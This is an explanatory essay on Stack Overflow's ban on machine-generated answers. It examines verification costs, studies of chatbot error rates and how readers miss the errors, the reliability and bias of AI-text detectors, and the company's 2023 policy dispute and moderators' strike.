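If users spend a minute producing each of 1,000 machine-generated answers and post them all, they need less than 17 hours in total. If an expert takes 15 minutes to check each answer, the checking takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

Suppose 20 specialists each give the site an hour a week. Together they can check 80 answers a week, so the 1,000 would take them about three months if no more arrived. If 200 new ones arrive every week, the backlog grows by 120 a week. More generally, Ma states that a review system can last only while the number of items, multiplied by the effort of checking each one, stays within what the reviewers can do together.

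Once the checkers have more answers than they can handle, a faster or cheaper chatbot no longer increases the number of confirmed answers. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that search for new knowledge, reaches the same result for discoveries: when verification takes far more resources than generation, the capacity to verify limits the rate of discovery. Martin Monperrus, writing about AI-generated research papers, states this as a rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He proposes automating the checking too. That works where a program can do the checking, but missing assumptions make prose hard to check for programs as well as people.

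Volunteers could also check only the most doubtful answers. How much this helps depends on how well they can identify those answers in advance. *NOVA* gives no general formula for dividing the effort, because any such formula would require knowing how well the ranking predicts which candidates are valid. If wrong answers look as good as right ones, sorting by appearance is little better than choosing at random, and could even be worse. Huang and colleagues warn that false articles citing real institutions are likely to go to the front of fact-checkers' queues and use up the time available for everything else.

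An origin rule greatly reduces the time moderators need, because they judge users instead of posts. If the 1,000 answers came from 100 accounts and each account took 15 minutes to judge, the work would take 25 hours instead of 250.

### Effort as a sign of knowledge

The work of writing used to limit the number of answers and also affected who wrote them. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Education separates the able from the less able only if it costs the less able more, and Spence counted time and psychological strain among the costs.

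His example has two kinds of worker, who are worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the abler worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 2, which leaves 0.5, so he does better to take the wage of 1. The abler worker spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can now tell them apart, even if she learned nothing useful. But if the cost of the 1.5 units fell to 0.1 for everyone, both workers would get the education, and the employer could no longer tell them apart by it.

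A plausible answer about databases worked in a similar way. Someone who knew the subject could write one in ten minutes, while a beginner might have needed an afternoon to earn the same points, so most beginners didn't bother. Plenty of people still wrote wrong answers by hand, but a fluent and detailed answer was some evidence that its author knew the field, which gave readers a reason to trust it before they had tested it. With a chatbot, the expert and the beginner both need about a minute, so the reader has to check the content.

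This kind of signal has lost value on the job site Freelancer.com. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely programmers' written proposals fitted the jobs they applied for. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a programmer's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. In a simulation without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

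In April 2023, the same site gave some of its users a tool that wrote proposals for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%, and fell further among employers with recent hiring experience. Yet the number of people hired and the number of jobs completed did not visibly change. This fits poorly with the simulation but doesn't contradict it, because we can't tell from those totals whether the ablest applicants got the work.

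The same has happened with scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with better peer review results in papers people wrote unaided, but with worse results in papers written with a model's help.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI is widely used for writing. Voters on a Q&A site probably include regulars who have learned to distrust polished writing and visitors from search engines who have not.

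Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and which a well-written proposal alone cannot raise. On Stack Overflow, however, a user who posts enough convincing chatbot answers can raise the reputation score that readers might use to decide whom to trust.

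## Why wrong answers look right, and how often they are wrong

Stack Overflow's moderators banned machine-generated answers partly because the answers were often wrong but usually looked good. Researchers have since tested both claims on several generations of models.

### A wrong answer and how to expose it

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, reprint a question from a beginner whose C++ program kept crashing. The program stores ten numbers in positions 0 to 9, and asks the user for a position, *i*, and a new value. It should store the value if the position exists and stop if it doesn't. Two conditions control this (the double bar means "or"):

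- Store the value if `i >= 0 || i < 10`.
- Stop the program if `i < 0 || i >= 10`.

ChatGPT's reply put the fault in the stop condition. According to the reply, this condition was always true because it used "or", so the beginner should change it to "and". That sounds like advice from an experienced programmer. Beginners do often confuse "and" with "or", and this one had, but in the store condition. To find this out, a reader has to take several steps:

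1. Try the diagnosis on a position that exists, such as 3. It is neither below 0 nor at least 10, so the stop condition is false, and the reply is wrong to call it always true.
2. Try the repair. With "and", the program would stop only for a number that is both below 0 and at least 10. There is no such number, so it would never stop.
3. Look for the real fault with a position that doesn't exist, such as 12. Since 12 is at least 0, the store condition is true, and the program writes outside its ten positions, into memory that may hold something else. This explains the crash.
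4. Change "or" to "and" in the store condition, leave the stop condition alone, and run the program with 3, 12 and −1.

A quick test could easily miss the problem. ChatGPT's version compiles, and it works when the user enters 3. Even entering 12 may not crash it immediately, because C++ doesn't check whether a program writes outside an array. Checking this answer takes only a beginner's knowledge of C++ and some patience, but with an unfamiliar library the reader would also have to look up what each function does.

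### Where the signs of quality come from

Few readers check every answer this way. In an experiment by Kabir and colleagues, seven of the 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and thorough and were easy to read.

The researchers also compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions. Words that give reasons, such as "because", were 24% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 10% less common, and fillers such as "you know" were 83% less common. Words that express certainty, such as "always", were no more common, so the confident tone probably came more from fewer signs of hesitation than from bold claims. ChatGPT's answers were also about a quarter longer on average in the study's main sample.

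A good answer on Stack Overflow usually names the problem, gives a reason and supplies corrected code. This style varies little from one subject to another, so a language model trained on many such answers can learn it easily and reproduce it even for a question it has misread. But the details that make an answer correct, such as which of two conditions contains the mistake, are different for every question. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and raters who can't check every detail may reward a clear and thorough style.

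The code looks polished too. Only 2% of the coding errors that Kabir and colleagues found were syntax errors, which a compiler reports immediately. Wrong logic (48%) and wrong use of library functions (39%), including functions that don't exist, were far more common. Developers still complained about this in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes outputs that "look plausible, compile, and still waste time".

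Even a correct explanation can seem more useful than it is. In an experiment in *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a model rewrote Python's error messages. Participants found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but the messages didn't necessarily help them fix the code.

### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

For their main test, Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They chose similar numbers of popular, average and little-viewed questions, and similar numbers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They practised on shared batches until their labels agreed closely, then divided up the rest. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained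 even one error of fact, concept, code or terminology.

By this standard, 52% of the answers were wrong. The rate was 58% for questions posted after ChatGPT's release and 47% for older ones, probably because the model's training data included more about the older topics. The rate was also higher for little-viewed questions (58%) than for popular ones (45%).

This supports the moderators' claim that the answers were often wrong, though the standard was so strict that working code with one misused term in the explanation would have failed. The study used the accepted human answers as a reference, so it gives no error rate for human answers and can't show how much worse ChatGPT was than a typical person on the site.

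The labelling took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer. That included practice and recording other faults, such as wordiness, so checking for correctness alone would have been quicker. But participants in the small experiment had only 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one human and one from ChatGPT. They got through about five questions on average, which left roughly two minutes per answer. They could run the code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow, and they failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers.

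The participants' familiarity with a topic made no significant difference. But the experiment had only 12 participants, 11 of them students, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

The researchers also tried GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. It got six right. If GPT-4 had corrected the same share of all the wrong answers and made no new mistakes, the error rate would have fallen from 52% to about 37%.

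### How readers miss errors

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, a line of code that checks the function's result and raises an error if it is wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and about half were faulty.

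The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones. They felt about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Catching a faulty assertion took them 123 seconds on average, while wrongly accepting one took 97.

The programmers did worst on an assertion for a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. The assertion works out the expected result from the first list but keeps any repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion noticed that it was faulty, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised it as correct. As with the code for the customer orders, the fault shows only when the data contain a repeat.

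Adding a plain-English explanation didn't help overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion did were the most harmful. Readers judged less accurately with them than with exact explanations, and felt more confident than readers who had no explanation.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud. The programmers judged an assertion faulty in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they used an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example mostly to confirm it. A reader persuaded by the explanation in ChatGPT's C++ reply has no such suspicion, and so has no reason to try position 3, which would expose the mistake within seconds.

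Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted who would judge accurately. This does not fit well with the moderators' claim that recognising wrong answers takes significant expertise. But the functions were short and needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about questions on, for example, an obscure database. For simple code, general experience may be less useful than the habit of looking for an input that makes the code fail.

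Many programmers admit they don't read AI-generated code closely. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Careful readers were less likely to report accepting code that later proved faulty, but 99% of respondents said they had done so at least once.

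### Newer models

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on tasks that a program can mark. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave seven models 185 programming tasks and ran their code against hidden tests. The weakest model solved 77% and the strongest 99%. In *PerfArena* (2026), 12 models solved more than 90% of a set of problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Such tasks state what the code must do, but a question on Stack Overflow may leave out a detail needed to answer it correctly.

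Results on factual questions and on questions about existing code have been weaker, though the models in these tests are older. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tested models on short factual questions about programming, and GPT-5 averaged 67% and GPT-4o 51%. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) has only 15 questions, all about code. Most models scored over 60% of the marks, but the best answered only three questions fully correctly.

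*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) provides the closest recent match to the Purdue study's measure. Leith used the model Claude Sonnet to build a 21,000-line program and then checked the claims in its replies. Two AI models marked the claims, and a person checked 400 of their verdicts. About 94% of simple factual claims were accurate, as were about 91% of explanations of how the code worked and 89% of diagnoses of what had gone wrong. But a reply usually contains several claims. If each of five claims has a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five will be right only 73% of the time. In Leith's data, 22 to 23% of replies contained at least one error.

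That is less than half of ChatGPT's 52% in 2023, but the two figures come from very different questions, and Leith's comes from a single project. Leith's figure still shows that a model can be right about nearly everything it is asked and yet include a mistake in one of every four or five replies.

People make mistakes too. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that programs written by AI agents failed less often than release-quality human versions. The AI versions had fewer memory errors, the kind behind the C++ crash, but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

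### Why the remaining errors are harder to find

When errors become rare, most of a reader's suspicions are mistaken. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the programmers rejected 49% of faulty assertions and 26% of correct ones. Suppose those rates stay the same however many assertions are faulty. If 50 of 100 are faulty, readers reject about 25 faulty assertions and 13 correct ones, so about a third of their objections are false alarms. If only five are faulty, they reject two or three of those and about 25 correct ones, so 91% of their objections are false alarms. A reader whose suspicions are wrong nine times out of ten may reasonably stop following them up.

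The remaining errors are also likely to be the more difficult ones, because AI agents now often test their own code before anyone else sees it. This removes the obvious failures and leaves readers with the mistakes that the tests didn't cover. Leith found that such tests exposed an error in 15 of 105 rounds of coding, although in eight of these the mistake was in the test itself. Experience with human mistakes may also help less than expected. Eight of 20 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) thought that many faults in AI code resembled human ones, but almost all of them also recognised bugs specific to AI.

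AI reviewers can do some of the searching for errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real bugs from software projects. The top five findings from the model Claude Opus 5 covered 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was added to the project, and 64% of the bugs that reviewers had missed and people discovered only later.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that explained their verdicts and suggested repairs accepted 0.8% of faulty programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If one program in 20 were faulty, about three-quarters of their objections would be false alarms. These false alarms would still be easier to deal with than a person's vague suspicion, because a developer could run the suggested repair against a set of tests.

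### The questions people still post

An average over all programming questions can mislead for Stack Overflow, because many people now ask an AI model first. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. A year earlier, 35% of developers said they turned to the site after problems with AI answers, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*. These figures cover visits, and most visitors never post a question, but those who do have probably changed their habits in a similar way.

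The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions and it answers 95% correctly. They notice 40 of the 50 wrong answers and post those questions on the site. Another 20 people post questions without trying a model first, and the model would get 19 of those right. If somebody pastes in the same model's answers to all 60 posted questions, only 19, or 32%, will be correct. In practice, the share would probably be higher, because a second attempt or a stronger model may succeed, and some askers will have described the problem more clearly on the site than they did to the chatbot.

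Answers to the posted questions may also be harder to check. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked developers how far they trusted AI output, the most common reply (48%) was that they trusted it when they could easily verify it. These developers can settle a question privately if running the code is enough to test the answer, but have more reason to ask other people if it isn't.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested models on an extreme case of such selection. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and kept 500 that were at least two years old and had attracted views and upvotes. Several models attempted them, and an AI checker screened the answers. People could check answers to 91 of the questions that passed, and only 10 were correct. The checker had often failed to notice made-up references.

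About nine in ten of these answers were wrong, even though they had been convincing enough to pass several rounds of automated checks. The researchers had removed questions that a model seemed able to answer, so we can infer little about ordinary questions from this result. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would do better.

The moderators' claim that machine-generated answers are often wrong is therefore out of date for short, well-specified programming tasks, if the poster used one of the best current models. It is still partly true of long explanations, which often contain one wrong statement among many correct ones. It is most likely to be true for questions that the asker's own chatbot has already failed to answer, which are probably a growing share of the questions people post. Specialists could test this by marking current models' answers to a month of new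 questions. At the Purdue researchers' pace of 25 minutes an answer, the 969 questions of September 2026 would take about 400 hours.

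## Telling machine-written answers from human ones

Volunteers can't check thousands of answers for correctness, but they can often judge more quickly whether a machine wrote them. A moderator who knows nothing about databases can still notice that one user has posted ten fluent answers on ten subjects within an hour.

But somebody then has to establish who wrote the answers, and disputes about that are harder to settle. Two people who disagree about the code for the customer orders can run it on a table in which somebody ordered twice on one date, but no such test shows who wrote it. The author knows, but has a reason to deny pasting in a chatbot's reply. Plagiarism software can at least show the page that somebody copied. A detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, gives only a verdict and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*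 (2026) notes that nobody can cross-check them.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each word. Chatbots tend to pick probable words, so the detector flags a text if its average is above a chosen threshold. But people write predictable sentences too. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran four detectors of this kind on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT's release, and each detector flagged more than 99% of them.

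The detector DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. Another detector, Binoculars, compares the probabilities from two related models. Developers can also train a program on texts labelled as human or machine-written, but it may pick up features of style that merely happen to be common in the machine-written examples.

Short texts are a problem for all of these methods. Suppose a detector averages its score over 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and has a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average for human texts, so that it wrongly flags 1% of them. An average over 50 tokens has twice the standard deviation, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the human average, and the detector wrongly flags 12%. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) gives the general formula. If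 the threshold is *z* standard deviations above the human average at *n*₀ tokens, the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)) of human texts at *n* tokens, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula assumes that the average human score stays the same at every length, which was true of Binoculars in Janga and Zhan's tests. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 17% at 50 tokens and 29% at 10. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the rate at 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 22% of machine-written texts at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend giving no verdict at lengths where a detector catches too few machine-written texts. They tested encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, so the exact figures may not apply to programming answers, but many of those are also short without the code.

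### The company's tests in 2023

In a private policy dated 29 May, Stack Exchange (2023) told moderators to stop using detectors and to stop suspending people for machine-generated content. The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 percentage points, and nearly all of these flags were false positives because people had written practically all of the posts. The rate fell to about 12% when several detectors had to agree, and rose to around 50% when a flag from either of two was enough. These rates are roughly what one would expect from two detectors that each wrongly flag 32% of posts and make unrelated mistakes, since both would flag 10% of posts and at least one would flag 54%.

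In June, the head of the company's community team, who posts as Philippe, gave more detail in *GPT on the platform*, a post on Meta Stack Exchange. His team randomly sampled 500 answers from before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long, and ran them through a detector from the AI company Hugging Face that scores texts from 0 to 1.

| Score needed for a flag | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
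| 0.50 | 18% (1 in 5.5) |
| 0.90 | 8% (1 in 13) |
| 0.97 | 5% (1 in 20) |
| 0.9975 | 2% (1 in 50), very uncertain |

The company wanted a rate below 1 in 50 before it would discuss using a detector. The bottom row is uncertain because 2% of 500 is only ten answers.

A user, kaya3, replied that hardly anybody trusted the tool at 0.50 or 0.90, and that the company's figures showed a stricter threshold working better. According to a comment under Stack Exchange's policy, moderators and users who tried detectors ignored scores below 90% and treated only much higher scores, such as 99.9%, as good evidence. Philippe warned that a very strict threshold might catch few machine-generated answers, but he gave no figures for how many the detector caught at any threshold. kaya3 did not think this mattered much, since rapid COVID tests also miss many cases and are still useful. That is a fair point as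 long as false positives are much rarer than correct detections, which depends on more than the detector.

### How many flags are wrong

The May policy first gave 50% as the error rate on human-written posts, then restated it as half of the flags being wrong. These are different measures, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many answers are machine-generated.

Suppose users post 1,000 answers, and 10% of them are machine-generated. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human answers. It flags 80 machine-generated answers and 45 of the 900 human ones, so 36% of its flags are wrong. If only 2% of the answers are machine-generated, a detector with the same error rates flags 16 of the 20 machine-generated answers and 49 of the 980 human ones, so about 75% of its flags are wrong.

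| Machine-generated answers | Human answers wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 20 | about 20 | 49% |
| 50% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |

The third row uses the company's own numbers. In early 2023, the company estimated that about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers were machine-generated. If it had scanned every answer with a detector that just met its 1-in-50 standard and caught 80% of the machine-generated answers, about half of the flags would have been wrong.

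The last row is closer to what moderators say they did, which was to look at answers that already seemed suspicious for other reasons. If half of those are machine-generated, few flags are wrong. The actual share of wrong flags is probably higher than the row shows, because human answers that arouse suspicion tend to read like a chatbot's, and a detector is likely to flag far more than 5% of those. A detector adds most when the suspicion came from something other than style, such as the speed of posting.

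### Suspensions and the moderators' replies

The company also looked at users who posted more than two answers in a week. Before moderators could suspend people for using ChatGPT, they suspended about 0.4% of these users within three weeks. Afterwards, they suspended 6.6%.

Philippe argued that there weren't enough machine-generated answers on the site to explain this. His team estimated their number from saved drafts. The software saves a draft several seconds after a user stops typing, so someone who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it on the page. The estimate fell from about 700 answers a week in early 2023 to between 70 and 100. But if the 6.6%, or 110 users, had each posted three machine-generated answers a week, there would have been 330. At that rate, 100 answers would account for only 33 users. By this reasoning, about 70% of the suspended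 users were innocent.

The conclusion depends heavily on the draft estimate. Philippe's team had checked it against other measures when machine-generated answers were at their peak, but kaya3 objected that users had had time to adapt since then. Someone who pastes in an answer and then rewords it to avoid suspicion leaves more drafts. Another user, SPArcheon, thought the estimate was no more trustworthy than the moderators' judgement, and suggested that the company and the moderator concerned each explain their reasoning on the same disputed post.

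Timing also makes the figure of 330 too high. A user who pasted in AI answers one week, wrote their own the next and was suspended the week after would count toward the 6.6% in each of the first two weeks.

Philippe wrote that losing 7% of active answerers would be a serious problem even if every suspension was correct. kaya3 replied that suspensions hurt the community only if the users were innocent, because people who paste in chatbot output aren't really taking part in it. The company had also linked the suspensions to a fall in the number of frequent answerers, whom it described as leaving. starball pointed out that someone who writes fewer answers has not necessarily left. He was still active but writing fewer answers, largely because there were fewer questions in his subjects. Across the network, the number of undeleted answers per new question had stayed close to 0.74.

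The moderators mainly replied that they had not relied on detectors. In a statement to the press, the company had linked detectors to a rise in "unnecessary suspensions". Mad Scientist answered in *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press* that detectors might contribute to a decision, but moderators made it by examining the posts. The company had told them only that it couldn't be sure the suspensions were correct, not that it knew they were unnecessary. Another moderator listed posting speed and writing style among the signs of AI use. In the comments preserved in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), a user described noticing an odd post and then looking through its author's history.

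Looking at several answers by one user should help because chance variation averages out, as it does in longer texts. It does not help an innocent user whose normal style resembles a chatbot's, because all their answers will look suspicious. The May policy includes this point about detectors. Comparing the answers with the user's writing from before ChatGPT deals with the problem, but newcomers have no earlier writing to compare.

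None of this shows how often the moderators were right. Staff reviewing appeals could normally confirm a moderator's decision, but with ChatGPT suspensions they often couldn't. They also admitted that they had no way to list mistaken decisions. One user proposed a blind test, in which moderators would try to pick out ChatGPT's answers from a mix of human and ChatGPT answers. Some users suggested making it more realistic by hiding how many ChatGPT answers there were, by presenting several answers from each user, or by choosing human answers that detectors had wrongly flagged. The user who proposed the test wondered why nobody seemed to have run one, since the company called its doubts about human judgement "evidence-backed".

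Research on human judgement gives the moderators limited support. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, cites earlier work in which people could not reliably recognise machine-written text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one machine-written and one human essay, the officers would rate the machine-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, if a commercial detector's verdict is taken as the truth. That is better than chance but far too unreliable to justify suspending someone over one text. Some volunteers on Stack Overflow had much more practice. One had saved links to 2,000 answers that he attributed to ChatGPT, though he couldn't confirm how many of them it had written.

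### Suspensions by country

Stack Exchange found that Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions for ChatGPT use as its share of participation would suggest. The ratio was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. Relative to participation, suspensions were six times as common in Pakistan as in the United States. The company thought this was probably because detectors flagged the writing of non-native English speakers as machine-written, and moderators had unknowingly adopted this bias.

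There was good evidence that the detectors of the time had such a bias. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. After an AI model improved the wording, that average fell to 11.6%.

But the company's comparison also assumed that people in every country used ChatGPT equally. Several users objected to this, and one cited Stack Overflow's own 2023 survey, in which 83.6% of Indian respondents used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country listed. In the 2025 admissions study, Isley and colleagues found machine-written essays in 69.3% of international applications and 38.6% of domestic ones, with no sign that the detector wrongly flagged international applicants more often. A gap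 in flags can therefore come entirely from a gap in use. That may not have been the case on Stack Overflow in 2023, when the detectors were much worse. Nobody knew how many of the suspended users in each country were innocent, so nobody could tell whether the gap came from differences in use or from wrongful flags.

### The evidence standard of August 2023

The May policy accepted as evidence only a user's unprompted admission or text obviously left over from a chatbot, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff date. Few users would ever supply either, and the moderators' strike followed within a week.

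After the strike, Stack Exchange withdrew the policy and introduced an interim standard. Moderators could act on one strong sign of machine generation or several weaker ones. They didn't have to record the signs each time, but had to be able to name them if staff asked. The company ruled out some kinds of evidence. Philippe apologised to moderators who had felt the May policy accused them of racism.

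Several weak signs together can be as informative as one strong sign. Suppose 10% of answers are machine-generated, so the odds that any one answer is machine-generated are 1 to 9. A sign that is 81 times as common in machine-generated answers as in human ones raises the odds to 81 to 9, or a 90% chance. Four signs that are each three times as common have the same combined effect, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81. But this works only if the signs occur independently of each other. A formal tone and tidy structure often go together in human writing, so a moderator who counts them as two separate signs will be too confident that an answer is machine-generated.

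The public doesn't know the signs. The moderators voted to keep them secret, because people who knew them could edit them out of their posts. The company was willing to publish some, though Philippe personally advised against it, since a published list "could be a road map to defeating them". But a suspended user can't dispute a sign without knowing what it is, and has to rely on staff to review the decision. Outsiders can't check how well the signs work either. A blind test would help, because the company could publish the moderators' error rate without revealing their methods.

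### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake longer human-written prose for AI text. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays of 250 to 500 words, and it flagged almost none of those written before ChatGPT. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested GPTZero and its competitor Pangram on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and found no false positives, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be about 1%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two tools correctly classified all 200 human texts and caught every unedited text from recent models.

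Park and colleagues tested 13 free detectors on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, and the false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on word rankings. After professional human editing, the share of manuscripts flagged by the detector MAGE fell from 17% to 8%, while the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32%. The authors and the content were the same, so the detectors must have been responding to style.

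Even good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, of which Pangram had labelled 108 as AI-generated and GPTZero had labelled the same 108 as human-written.

Even better software may be unable to avoid some false positives, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers this problem. Suppose 10% of writers are so similar to a chatbot that no test can flag its texts more than 5 percentage points more often than theirs. A detector that catches 80% of the chatbot's texts must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these writers' texts, which alone makes the false positive rate for all writers at least 7.5%. Garland's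 10% and 5 points are illustrative, and the commercial results suggest that they are too pessimistic for texts of several hundred words. If a detector catches 80% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags no more than 1% of human ones, at most 1.3% of writers can be that similar to the chatbot. Human and chatbot writing probably overlap more in short answers, which give people less room to show a personal style.

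Length may also matter for non-native speakers. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported after the 2023 experiment that its tool's results differed significantly between native and non-native speakers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Many Stack Overflow answers are shorter than that, so the good results on admissions essays offer its users only weak reassurance.

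Evasion and polishing are now bigger problems than false accusations on long, unedited texts. Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After the researchers ran all the machine-written versions through a "humanizer", a program designed to fool detectors, each detector flagged at most 4% of them.

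Flagging AI-polished text would be correct on Stack Overflow, which forbids AI rewording, but could be a mistake on MathOverflow, which allows users to polish grammar with a model if they disclose it. A detector cannot distinguish a mathematician who did only that from someone who pasted in a machine's proof. On both sites, a careless but honest user is easier to catch than someone who deliberately hides the source.

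### Origin rules and quality rules

In May 2023, Stack Exchange's alternative to the ban was to judge answers on quality. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting a flood of poor answers, as long as poor quality was the reason. A moderator called Makyen replied below the policy post that judging each machine-generated answer on quality would need at least ten times as many people as the site had or could get, especially subject experts. Checking answers takes more work than generating them, and the company didn't explain who would do the checking.

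This comparison leaves out one advantage of a quality rule, which is that other people can check the decisions. If a moderator deletes a user's answer as wrong, the user can run the code and show that it works. An innocent user accused of pasting an AI answer has much less to show. Saved drafts might help, since a long series of them suggests that somebody wrote the answer on the page. But having few drafts proves nothing, because many people write elsewhere and paste in their own work.

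Mistakes under the two rules also harm different people. When moderators mistake a person's answers for a machine's, an honest contributor loses posts and perhaps an account. When they miss poor quality, readers get a wrong answer. A site that cares mostly about its readers may reasonably accept more mistakes that hurt contributors, but it also needs those contributors to write and check answers.

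Some measures don't require judging whether a person or a machine wrote an answer. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of three, which cut the maximum number of answers they could post in an hour from about 20 to two. The settlement after the strike included a warning for users who paste text into the answer box. The warning may stop people who don't know about the ban, and it doesn't accuse anyone.

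A site can also use a post's origin to decide whether it needs attention. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, the operator of a small forum describes an AI tool that scans new members' topics, flags suspected machine writing and gives a reason for each flag. Moderators can then release posts flagged by mistake. The operator calls the tool very accurate but gives no error rate. Mistakes matter less there because a flag leads to a polite message rather than a month's suspension.

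For suspensions, an origin rule makes most sense when a large share of answers are machine-generated and most of those are wrong, because moderators then punish few innocent people and delete few correct answers. Both conditions were plausible in December 2022. Models have since improved, so a smaller share of their answers are wrong, and the ban itself may reduce the share of answers that are machine-generated. If that share falls from 10% to 2%, the share of flags that are wrong in the worked example rises from 36% to 75%, unless moderators require stronger evidence.

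## The 2023 moderators' strike and who bears the cost of checking

In May 2023 the company in effect imposed a quality rule on the whole network without consulting the volunteers, and many of them stopped work within a week.

### From a private instruction to a strike

The company gave its instruction in a private forum for moderators on Monday 29 May, a public holiday in the United States. Stack Exchange (2023) ruled out detectors and told moderators to decline any user report based on "intuition". It also withdrew their power to suspend people for 30 days for a first offence. The company admitted that this left enforcement "in pretty rough shape".

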